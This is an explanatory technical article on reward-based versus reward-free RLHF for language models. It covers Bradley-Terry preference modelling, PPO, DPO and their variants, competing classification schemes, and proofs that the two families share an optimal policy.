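# Reward-based versus reward-free RLHF: classification, theory, stability and cost

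## Two ways to train a language model on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a model on people's judgements about which outputs are better. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and later to train language models to summarise text. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 across a broad range of written instructions and named the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the procedure, which later surveys treat as the standard pipeline.

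A reward-based method uses human judgements to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. It then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. A reward-free method trains the language model on the judgements directly. The standard example is direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler replacement for the older reward-based pipeline. The labels "reward-based" and "reward-free" follow *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), but they fit some methods badly. In their standard forms, both types of method start from the same kind of data and aim at the same mathematical objective.

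### Demonstrations and comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of these probabilities over the response's tokens. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In RLHF, the policy is the language model, and an action is usually a complete response.

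Pre-training on large amounts of text produces a model that continues documents, which is a different skill from answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B receives an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and the 2009 calendar.

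Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. People write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 training prompts for InstructGPT), and training raises the probability the model assigns to those answers. One copy of the fine-tuned model is the starting point for preference training. Another copy stays frozen as the reference policy, π_ref, the baseline for measuring how far the model moves in later stages.

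Good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there may be no single correct answer to write down. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), notes that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Its running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL gave only the name Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The resulting preference pair consists of the prompt x, the preferred response y_w (w for "win") and the rejected response y_l (l for "lose"). It includes no score for either response and no reason for the choice, so it doesn't show whether the annotator preferred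 GPT-4's answer for its correct name or its caution.

For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. Labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A method that treated every label as a fact about quality would therefore fit a lot of noise, so both reward-based and reward-free methods use a model of human choice that allows for noise.

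### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from a simple account of how people choose. Each response has a reward r(x, y), a number for how good it is. The annotator perceives that reward plus a random error, and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the standard Gumbel distribution, then the probability that the annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

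P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a reward difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. The derivation of DPO depends on this. The model also simplifies human judgement. It reduces quality to one number, which forces a consistent ranking, and in its basic form it assumes that all annotators share one reward function, although Liu and colleagues note that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values.

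### The objective

Given a reward, it might seem enough to make the average reward as high as possible. RLHF instead subtracts a cost for moving away from the reference policy:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses to them. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

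Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this KL penalty. A learned reward is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on, so a policy that produces very different responses may get high scores for poor text. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy could end up repeating one high-scoring answer.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. Leaving the policy unchanged gives an average reward of 0.3 with no divergence penalty. Always answering B gives a reward of 1, but the divergence rises to log(1/0.3), about 1.20, so the objective is 1 − 0.5 × 1.20 = 0.40. The best policy lies between these two and can be calculated exactly with a formula. The reward-based pipeline approaches this optimum by trial and error, whereas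 DPO starts from the formula.

### The reward-based pipeline

The pipeline begins by building the reward model. Engineers typically take the fine-tuned language model, remove its final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They then train this network on the preference pairs with the loss

L_RM = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

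averaged over the dataset. The loss is close to zero when the preferred response scores far above the rejected one, and large when the order is wrong. Minimising it amounts to logistic regression on differences in score, and it gives the rewards under which the observed choices are most probable according to Bradley-Terry. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for this stage. To see how well such models carry over to other people, they split their labellers into five groups and trained on four at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. This is close to the rate at which labellers agreed with each other, but it still leaves the policy training against an imperfect score.

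The next step is reinforcement learning, because the policy produces text by sampling discrete tokens and gradient descent cannot pass a derivative through that sampling. Policy-gradient methods instead sample responses, score them, and raise or lower the probability of each according to its score. The classic choice is proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) developed it for robotics simulations and video games. In each round of RLHF, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished response. The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each token turned out than expected and takes several gradient steps on the batch. It then discards the batch, and the updated policy writes new responses for the next round. This stage uses no human labels; InstructGPT's 31,000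 PPO prompts, for example, had none.

PPO estimates the expected reward with another network, the critic, also known as the value function. The critic reads a partial response and predicts the reward still to come. The advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction, and PPO weights its updates by the advantage instead of the raw reward. This removes much of the noise, because a good score may reflect an easy prompt, where nearly every answer scores well, rather than the particular words chosen. In an illustration by Lambert, a response ends with a reward of 0.73. The critic predicted 0.45 at the first token, so that token gets an advantage of 0.28. By the last token, the critic's prediction has reached 0.73, so the advantage is zero.

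The critic and the reward model are easy to confuse because both output numbers, and InstructGPT's critic started as a copy of the reward model. The reward model learns from human comparisons, scores complete responses and normally stays fixed during the reinforcement learning stage. The critic learns from the policy's recent responses and must keep updating because the expected reward changes as the policy improves. The *Reinforcement Learning* chapter in the web edition of Lambert's book lists them separately among the four models in PPO training: the policy, the frozen reference, the reward model and the critic.

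Clipping limits how much the policy can gain from a single batch. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the batch. For a token with advantage A, PPO maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 at sampling time and a positive advantage. Updates may raise its probability, but beyond 0.12 the formula goes flat and that token contributes no further gradient. With a negative advantage the flat region begins below 0.08. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the gradient keeps its full strength and pulls it back.

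Schulman and colleagues introduced clipping because repeated steps on the same samples often led to destructively large updates. They tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The algorithm averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. Those policies were small networks learning from scratch, whereas a language model is already competent when RLHF begins. Zeng and colleagues report an argument that a language model's gradients are not noisy enough to need such a cautious mechanism.

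Clipping compares the policy only with its version from the start of the round, so many small permitted steps can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty instead compares the policy with the frozen reference and grows as the policy drifts from it. In InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted this penalty from the reward at every token to limit reward over-optimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers does not.

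Other reinforcement learning methods drop the critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, samples several responses to the same prompt. To get each response's advantage, it subtracts the group's average reward from that response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient method, weights each response by its reward. Its variant RLOO, which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to RLHF, first subtracts the average reward of the other responses to that prompt.

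### How DPO does without the reward model

DPO comes from solving the objective on paper before any training takes place. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, for each prompt, of the average of

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β

over the policy's responses. Now define a new distribution, which takes the reference probability of each response, multiplies it by the exponential of its reward over β, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

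π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

The normaliser Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all possible responses y. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the optimal policy is π*.

For the three responses above, the exponential factor is e⁰ = 1 for A and C and e² ≈ 7.389 for B. The products sum to Z ≈ 2.917, and dividing each product by Z gives the optimum.

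| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | Optimal probability | β × log(optimal/reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.171 | −0.535 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 7.389 | 2.217 | 0.760 | 0.465 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.069 | −0.535 |

This policy achieves an objective value of about 0.535, compared with 0.30 for the reference and 0.40 for always answering B. A and C have equal rewards, so both lose probability to B but keep their original ratio of five to two. The optimal probability of B depends strongly on β. It is only 0.34 at β = 5, barely above the reference, and more than 0.999 at β = 0.1.

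Z can be computed by hand when there are only three responses, but it can't be computed for a real language model. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible sequences of just 100 tokens, and Z is a sum over all of them. The formula for the optimum was known well before DPO, but this sum made it hard to use.

Rafailov and colleagues found a use for it by turning the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

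r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It is β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, so we can calculate it from the two models. In the table it is 0.465 for B and −0.535 for A. Adding β log Z, which is 0.535 here, gives the original rewards of 1 for B and 0 for A.

The second term still contains the intractable sum, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so the term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The Bradley-Terry model uses only this difference, so there is no need to compute Z. In the example, the implicit reward of B minus that of A is 0.465 − (−0.535) = 1, which equals the true difference in reward.

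All that remains is to put the implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and to replace the unknown optimum π* with the policy in training, π. The DPO loss for a pair is

L_DPO = −log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] ).

This is the reward model's loss from the classic pipeline, with the implicit reward replacing the scalar output. The same network is now both the policy and the reward model, hence the subtitle of the DPO paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Lambert remarks that people often miss this and think DPO trains a policy without a reward. DPO still uses a reward, but it omits the separate reward network and the reinforcement learning loop.

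Suppose 731 of 1,000 annotators prefer B to A, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a reward difference of 1. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted probability of preferring B is 0.5, and the average loss is log 2, about 0.693. The loss falls to its minimum of about 0.582 when the implicit reward difference reaches 1, as it does at the optimal policy. Comparisons that include C determine the remaining probability.

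Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response, y_w, and lowers that of the rejected one, y_l. It scales these changes by σ( r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w) ), where r̂ is the implicit reward, so pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly get more weight. This factor starts at 0.5 for every pair. It rises to 0.88 for a pair ranked wrongly by 2 points and falls to 0.12 for one ranked correctly by 2 points. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

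The derivation assumes that people choose roughly as Bradley-Terry describes and that the policy can represent any distribution, including π*. A real network meets the second assumption only approximately, so PPO and DPO may no longer share an optimum.

### Offline and on-policy data

The original form of DPO uses offline data, meaning that the responses are fixed before training begins. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the reference policy generates pairs of responses, people label them, and the model then trains on the labeled pairs. In practice, researchers often reuse public datasets whose responses came from another model. One of the DPO experiments used Anthropic's collection of 170,000 dialogues, with responses from a language model that the dataset does not identify. Rafailov and colleagues had no matching reference policy, so they first fine-tuned an open model, Pythia-2.8B,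 on the preferred responses alone to get a reference policy closer to the data.

PPO uses on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model as it trains. When the model develops a new behavior, good or bad, that behavior appears in the next batch and the reward model scores it. The data is not perfectly on-policy, because PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch and the later steps use responses from a slightly older policy, but clipping keeps the difference between the two policies small.

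PPO generates new responses during training but collects no new human judgements. A reward model trained on earlier human comparisons scores the responses. A developer can then collect comparisons of the improved policy's responses, train a new reward model and repeat the cycle. Ouyang and colleagues did this to some extent, though most of their comparisons were of responses from the supervised models.

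The literature uses these terms more loosely than these definitions do. Lambert describes preference datasets, such as the one for the open model Tülu 3, that developers consider on-policy because some of the responses come from the model they are about to tune. Such a dataset is still offline in the strict sense if it stays fixed once training starts, although its responses resemble the policy's own more closely than responses from other sources would.

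The DPO loss can also be used with new data. In online or iterative DPO, the current policy generates new pairs during training, and a reward model, a judge model or human annotators choose the winner of each pair. PPO therefore differs from ordinary DPO in its use of a reward model, its use of newly generated responses and its optimiser. Online DPO with a reward model as the labeller shares the first two features with PPO but keeps the DPO loss, so including it in a comparison helps show where a measured difference comes from.

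## How the methods are classified, and which ones fit neither class

Xu and colleagues classify RLHF methods by whether they build a reward model. Reward-based methods maximise that model's scores with an actor-critic algorithm such as PPO, which trains a policy and a critic together. Reward-free methods "eliminate the explicit use of a reward function". These include DPO, as well as RRHF and PRO, which learn from ranked lists of responses instead of pairs.

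*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (Ji, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two names with slightly different definitions. Its reward-free methods have no reward model, and its reward-based methods don't need a critic, since they include REINFORCE. The two papers classify PPO and DPO the same way. Neither has a clear place for a method that uses a reward but no learned reward model, such as training on maths problems with a program that checks the answers.

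### Variants of DPO

Many reward-free methods are DPO with one part of the loss changed. To compare them, let h(y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) be the implicit reward of a response y, and let m = h(y_w) − h(y_l) be the margin between the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l. DPO's loss is −log σ(m), which keeps falling however large the margin gets.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets a target for the margin, m. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives its loss as (m − 1)². At a margin of 3, the DPO loss has dropped to about 0.05 but the IPO loss is 4, so IPO pulls the margin back towards 1.

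Liu, Shi and Sun describe a general framework that includes IPO. The framework maximises the average of Ψ( P(y ≻ y′ | x) ) minus the usual KL penalty, where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the reference policy, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds, log( q/(1 − q) ), and the Bradley-Terry model holds, then Ψ equals r(x, y) − r(x, y′), and the optimum is the same as for PPO and DPO. IPO instead uses the probability itself, so a response that wins every comparison counts as 1 rather than infinity.

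Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, uses individual responses labeled good or bad instead of pairs. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, write the loss as λ_D [1 − σ( h(y) − z )] for a good response and λ_U [1 − σ( z − h(y) )] for a bad one. The baseline z measures how far the policy has moved from the reference on the current batch. The two weights, λ_D and λ_U, let a developer compensate for having many more labels of one kind.

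Simple preference optimization (SimPO) replaces h(y) with (β/|y|) log π(y|x), where |y| is the number of tokens in y, and subtracts a target margin γ inside the sigmoid. A response's score is therefore β times its average log-probability per token under the policy. SimPO needs no reference policy, which saves memory. Researchers call it "reference-free", which is different from reward-free. PPO without the KL penalty would need no reference policy but would still use a reward model, and DPO uses a reference policy even though it has no reward model.

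Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) also drops the reference policy. Its loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred response plus a term that compares the odds of the preferred and rejected responses, so supervised fine-tuning and preference training happen in the same run.

P²O, a recent variant by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, multiplies the implicit reward of each response by PPO's ratio ρ, taken over the whole response instead of a single token, and clips it as PPO does. It uses fixed data and has no reward model or critic, so clipping by itself doesn't make a method reward-based.

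### Other ways to divide the field

Some papers classify methods by whether they use reinforcement learning. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, puts RLOO and GRPO among the RL-based methods and DPO and KTO among the RL-free ones, then argues that the gap between them is small. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by the response's reward minus a baseline. With a reward of +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and a baseline of 0, this gives the DPO gradient, apart from the weighting factor β σ( h(y_l) − h(y_w) ). The argument does not account for the fact that REINFORCE uses on-policy data and ordinary DPO does not.

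Liu, Shi and Sun count stages instead. DPO has one stage and the reward-based pipeline has two, so in the pipeline, errors in the estimated reward carry over into the policy. Their count leaves out supervised fine-tuning, which other authors include. Raheja and Pochhi call ORPO "single-stage" because it includes supervised fine-tuning, which is usually a separate step before DPO.

Another scheme distinguishes explicit from implicit rewards. *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) includes this distinction among the 13 properties in its table of 33 entries. The table lists InstructGPT's reward as explicit and those of DPO, IPO and KTO as implicit. It also lists PRO's as explicit, although Xu and colleagues count PRO as reward-free. The column is blank for eight entries, including RRHF, SimPO and ORPO, but Raheja and Pochhi treat SimPO's average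 log-probability as an implicit reward. The surveys disagree about individual methods even when they agree on what the two labels mean.

*Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) argues that separating reinforcement learning from supervised methods hides what they have in common. It instead divides preference learning into model, data, feedback and algorithm. Feedback can come from people, a reward model, a stronger language model or a rule. Under this division, whether the data are on-policy depends on how a developer collects them, not on the choice between PPO and DPO.

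They also write the gradient of every training method in the same form, as the gradient of each response token's log-probability multiplied by a coefficient. Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem, two right and two wrong. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps the right answers and trains on them as if they were demonstrations, so the coefficients are 1, 1, 0 and 0. GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, subtracts the average of 0.5 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.5, which gives 1, 1, −1 and −1. DPO, trained on a pair of answers, starts with a coefficient of β/2 for the right answer and −β/2 for the wrong one. REINFORCE without a baseline gives 1, 1, 0 and 0, the same as rejection sampling, although only REINFORCE counts as reinforcement learning.

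*Beyond RLHF* (2025) classifies methods by whether they need a reward model and whether they need reinforcement learning. The standard pipeline needs both, DPO needs neither, and a third class needs only a reward model. The scheme has no class for reinforcement learning without a learned reward model, where training on checkable answers would belong.

### Methods that cross the boundary

Reward distillation methods are the clearest examples of using a reward model without reinforcement learning. REBEL, which *Beyond RLHF* puts in this class, takes two responses to a prompt and scores both with a reward model. It then trains the policy with a squared loss, so that the difference between the two log-ratios of policy to reference matches a constant times the difference in scores. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, apply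 the same regression to a fixed dataset. They compute all the scores once, before training, and the rest of the procedure is almost identical to DPO.

A difference in reward scores measures how much better one response is than another, which a binary label does not. If the reward model scores one response 1 point above another, the regression target for the difference in their implicit rewards is also 1. The policy therefore has an implicit reward, as in DPO, but learns it from an explicit reward model, as in the standard pipeline.

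*DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a reward model. For each prompt, it takes a short list of candidate responses and converts the policy's average log-probability per token for each one into a probability distribution over the list. It then multiplies each candidate's probability by the exponential of a constant times its reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A cross-entropy loss trains the policy to match this target distribution.

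This is the optimal-policy formula from the DPO derivation, with the current policy replacing the frozen reference. The normaliser Z is easy to compute here because it sums over a few candidates rather than every possible text.

In a test on the small model Pythia-410M, DDO-RM ranked 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly, against 52.4% for DPO. Zhang and colleagues point out that DPO had no reward model, so the result doesn't show whether their update rule is better. They consider PPO with the same reward model the fairest comparison.

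Online DPO and iterative DPO, which generates a whole dataset before each round of training, can be either reward-based or reward-free, depending on who or what labels the new pairs. If people choose the winners, the method is reward-free because no reward model takes part. If a reward model chooses them, the method is reward-based, because it fits a reward model to human preferences and then trains the policy towards responses that score well. The loss is the same in both cases. Xu and colleagues themselves tested an iterative version of DPO, and they note that the published versions of this method use a learned reward model.

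HyPO uses fresh samples without a reward. Raheja and Pochhi describe it as the DPO loss on a fixed dataset plus a KL penalty estimated from the policy's own new responses. Those responses don't need labels or scores, because the penalty depends only on their probabilities under the policy and the reference model.

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without training the policy. The policy generates n responses to a user's prompt, and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest. Ji and colleagues list this as an advantage of having a separate reward model. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer then trains the policy on the selected responses. This is ordinary supervised learning, and a rule can select the responses instead of a reward model.

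GRPO has no critic, but it still needs a reward, since something has to score every response in the group. Zhang and colleagues allow for either a reward model or a verifier, a program that checks answers. The formula works with any numerical score, although Liu, Jiang and colleagues write as if GRPO and its descendants always need checkable rewards.

When answers can be checked, the reward comes from a rule, such as whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests. It requires no preference data, so strictly speaking this is not learning from human feedback. Xu and colleagues note that reward modelling is unnecessary when the reward is known, because that reward can be used directly in the RLHF objective. Such training has an explicit reward but falls outside their definition of a reward-based method, which begins by learning a reward model from preferences.

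Nash learning from human feedback has a separate learned model but no reward. The model takes two responses and gives the probability that people prefer the first. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls this the "general preference" approach. The model can represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A single score per response cannot, because A would have to score higher than itself. Training looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average. If the three preferences in the cycle are certain and there is no penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the equilibrium is to give each response a third of the time, which wins half the comparisons against any policy.

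### Whether DPO is reward-free

The objection to calling DPO reward-free is that it fits an implicit reward. Even Liu, Jiang and colleagues, who use "reward-free" in their paper's subtitle, list P²O's reward as "Implicit" in their comparison table. Reward distillation also supports the objection, since matching the log-ratio to a reward model's scores would make little sense if the log-ratio did not behave like a reward.

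Cai argues instead that the true rewards in DPO are +1 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one, and that the log-ratio only determines how much weight each pair gets. Cai's reason is that swapping the labels would train the model in the opposite direction. But swapping the labels before training a reward model would reverse its scores too, so this doesn't distinguish DPO from the standard pipeline. The +1 and −1 also leave out the size of the preference, which the implicit reward recovers when the Bradley-Terry model holds and there are enough comparisons.

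*Beyond RLHF* shows that a loss very similar to DPO's can come from an argument with no reward in it. The paper assumes that there is an ideal language model π*, and that people prefer response a to response b with probability

π*(a|x)^γ / ( π*(a|x)^γ + π*(b|x)^γ ).

Fitting a policy to comparisons by maximum likelihood then gives the loss −log σ( γ log[ π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) ] ), and the method adds an ordinary KL penalty. The paper calls γ log π(y|x) a reward, but only "for convenience". Whether a loss of this type contains a reward therefore depends partly on the assumptions used to derive it.

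The usual reply is that "reward-free" describes the training procedure. Xu and colleagues use the term to mean only that a method doesn't explicitly use a reward function, and they state that DPO expresses the reward through the policy. In this sense the label is accurate and useful, because leaving out the reward model changes what a developer has to build, store and run. "Reward-model-free", which Liu, Jiang and colleagues also use, means the same thing without suggesting that the reward is absent from the mathematics.

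The term "reward-free" has an unrelated meaning in reinforcement learning theory. In reward-free exploration, an agent explores an environment without receiving rewards and collects enough data to plan well for whatever reward function it gets later. DPO is not reward-free in this sense, because its data contain preferences from the start.

### Four separate axes

Methods that are hard to classify become easier to place if we consider separately the form of the reward, the source of the responses, the source of the labels or scores, and the optimiser. PPO and ordinary DPO differ in all four, so any of them could explain a difference in their results. REBEL and offline reward distillation differ only in the source of the responses, so comparing them shows the effect of that source much more clearly.

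| Method | Form of reward | Source of responses | Source of labels or scores | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO in the standard pipeline | Explicit reward model | Current policy | Reward model | Policy gradient with a critic |
| GRPO on checkable answers | Rule or program | Current policy | Rule or program | Policy gradient with a group average |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Explicit reward model or rule | Current or earlier policy | Reward model or rule | Supervised loss on the selected responses |
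| REBEL | Implicit, matched to an explicit reward model | Current policy | Reward model | Squared loss on pairs |
| Offline reward distillation | Implicit, matched to an explicit reward model | Fixed dataset | Reward model | Squared loss on pairs |
| DDO-RM | Explicit reward model | List of candidates (fixed pairs in the published test) | Reward model | Cross-entropy with a target distribution |
| Online DPO with a reward model | Implicit in the loss, explicit in the labelling | Current policy | Reward model | Logistic loss on pairs |
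| DPO | Implicit | Fixed dataset | People or an AI judge | Logistic loss on pairs |
| IPO | Implicit | Fixed dataset | People or an AI judge | Squared loss with a target margin |
| KTO | Implicit | Fixed dataset | Good or bad labels on single responses | Loss based on prospect theory |
| SimPO | Implicit, with no reference policy | Fixed dataset | People or an AI judge | Logistic loss with a target margin |
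| Nash learning | None; a pairwise preference model | Current policy | Preference model | Updates towards an equilibrium |

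## Proofs that the two families have the same optimum

PPO and ordinary DPO use different data, labels and optimisers, but under certain assumptions they have the same optimal policy. Suppose one developer fits a reward model to a set of comparisons, then finds the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective for that reward. Another minimises the DPO loss on the same comparisons, with the same β and reference policy. Under those assumptions, both arrive at the same policy. The equivalence doesn't cover how quickly they reach it or what policies they have if they stop early.

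### The assumptions

The simplest version of the claim needs four assumptions:

- Annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes, for some true reward.
- Both developers optimise exactly, so every loss and objective reaches its best possible value.
- The reward class and the policy class match. For every reward function that the reward model can represent, the language model can represent the optimal policy, and the reverse.
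- The policy class contains the optimal policy.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that Rafailov and colleagues worked with tabular classes, which have a separate free parameter for every response to every prompt. A tabular class can represent any reward and any policy, so the last two assumptions hold automatically. A neural network shares its parameters across all responses, so these assumptions may fail. Shi and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, both methods then reach the highest possible value of the true objective.

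Reward-based RLHF and DPO can have the same optimal policy even if human preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, as Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Take any reward r and its optimal policy π_r. As in the DPO derivation, the implicit reward of π_r gives the same reward differences as r, so the reward model's loss at r equals the DPO loss at π_r. If r is the best-fitting reward, no policy can have a lower DPO loss than π_r, because such a policy's implicit reward would fit the data better than r.

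Reward-based and reward-free methods can share an optimal policy that ignores strong preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time, and the data contain the three pairs equally often. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so both methods return the reference policy unchanged. If preferences do follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted reward converges to the true one as the data grow, and the shared policy is the one the developers wanted.

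Because the proofs assume exact optimisation, they also leave out a difference between the methods. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum, whereas PPO applies its KL penalty throughout training.

### A proof by projection

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove the equivalence for a fixed, finite set of comparisons, even if it covers the possible responses poorly. Each policy π defines a reward function, log π(y|x), and the theorem assumes that the reward models represent exactly these functions.

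Their Theorem 2.2 leaves out the reference policy and sets β to 1. In place of the KL penalty it uses an entropy bonus, H(π), which is larger for policies that spread their probability over many responses. With exact optimisation and matching classes,

argmax over π of { E[ r̂(x, y) ] + H(π) } = argmax over π of { Σ log σ( log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) ) }.

The left side is the reward-based method, where r̂ is the reward model that best fits the comparisons. The right side is a version of DPO with no reference policy.

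The proof uses the fact that maximum likelihood does not change under reparameterisation. If a coin lands heads 7 times in 10, we can estimate the probability of heads as 0.7 or the log-odds as about 0.85, and both describe the same coin. Similarly, fitting a reward and fitting a policy are the same search when the two classes contain the same functions. If π̂ is the best-fitting policy, the best-fitting reward is r̂ = log π̂. The reinforcement learning stage then recovers the policy proportional to exp(r̂), which is π̂, the policy that direct training would have found.

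Swamy and colleagues also describe this geometrically, using KL projections, which find the member of a class with the smallest KL divergence from a given distribution. Maximum likelihood fitting minimises forward KL, which averages over the data. They prove that the reinforcement learning stage minimises the reverse KL between the policy and the distribution proportional to exp(r̂). Reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses. The reward-based method therefore projects the data onto the reward class with forward KL, then projects the result onto the policy class with reverse KL, while DPO projects the data directly onto the policy class. When the classes match, a policy can represent the result of the first projection exactly, so the second projection changes nothing.

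Theorem 2.3 restores the reference policy, so the direct loss becomes the DPO loss and the entropy bonus becomes the KL penalty. The best-fitting reward is now log(π̂/π_ref), and multiplying π_ref by the exponential of this reward gives π̂ again. This version also assumes realisability, meaning that the policy class contains the best of all possible policies. If it doesn't, the reverse projection gives only an approximation, which may differ from the one DPO finds.

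Because the theorems hold for any dataset, a bad dataset leads both methods to the same bad policy. It may also fail to determine a single optimum. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C a third each, the data compare only A with B, A wins 75% of the time, and β is 1. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever A is three times as likely as B. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.167 and 0.333 satisfy this, and so do 0.05, 0.017 and 0.933. These two policies are optimal for reward functions that fit the data equally well and differ only in their scores for C. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods share the same set of optima. The optimum a real network reaches depends on how it generalises to responses outside the data, so two training runs could produce very different policies without contradicting the theorem.

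### Why a reward model adds no information

The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, leads to a similar conclusion. Processing data cannot add information about where the data came from, and a reward model is a processed version of the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues conclude that training one can only lose information about human preferences. Sampling new responses from the policy doesn't add any either, because the reward model, not people, labels them. In principle, a developer with a reward model could calculate the optimal policy with a planning algorithm, without drawing any samples.

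A related result holds for training on demonstrations. SPIN runs online DPO with a human-written answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In a variant with a linear loss, the term from the model's own answers averages to zero, so the expected gradient is the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

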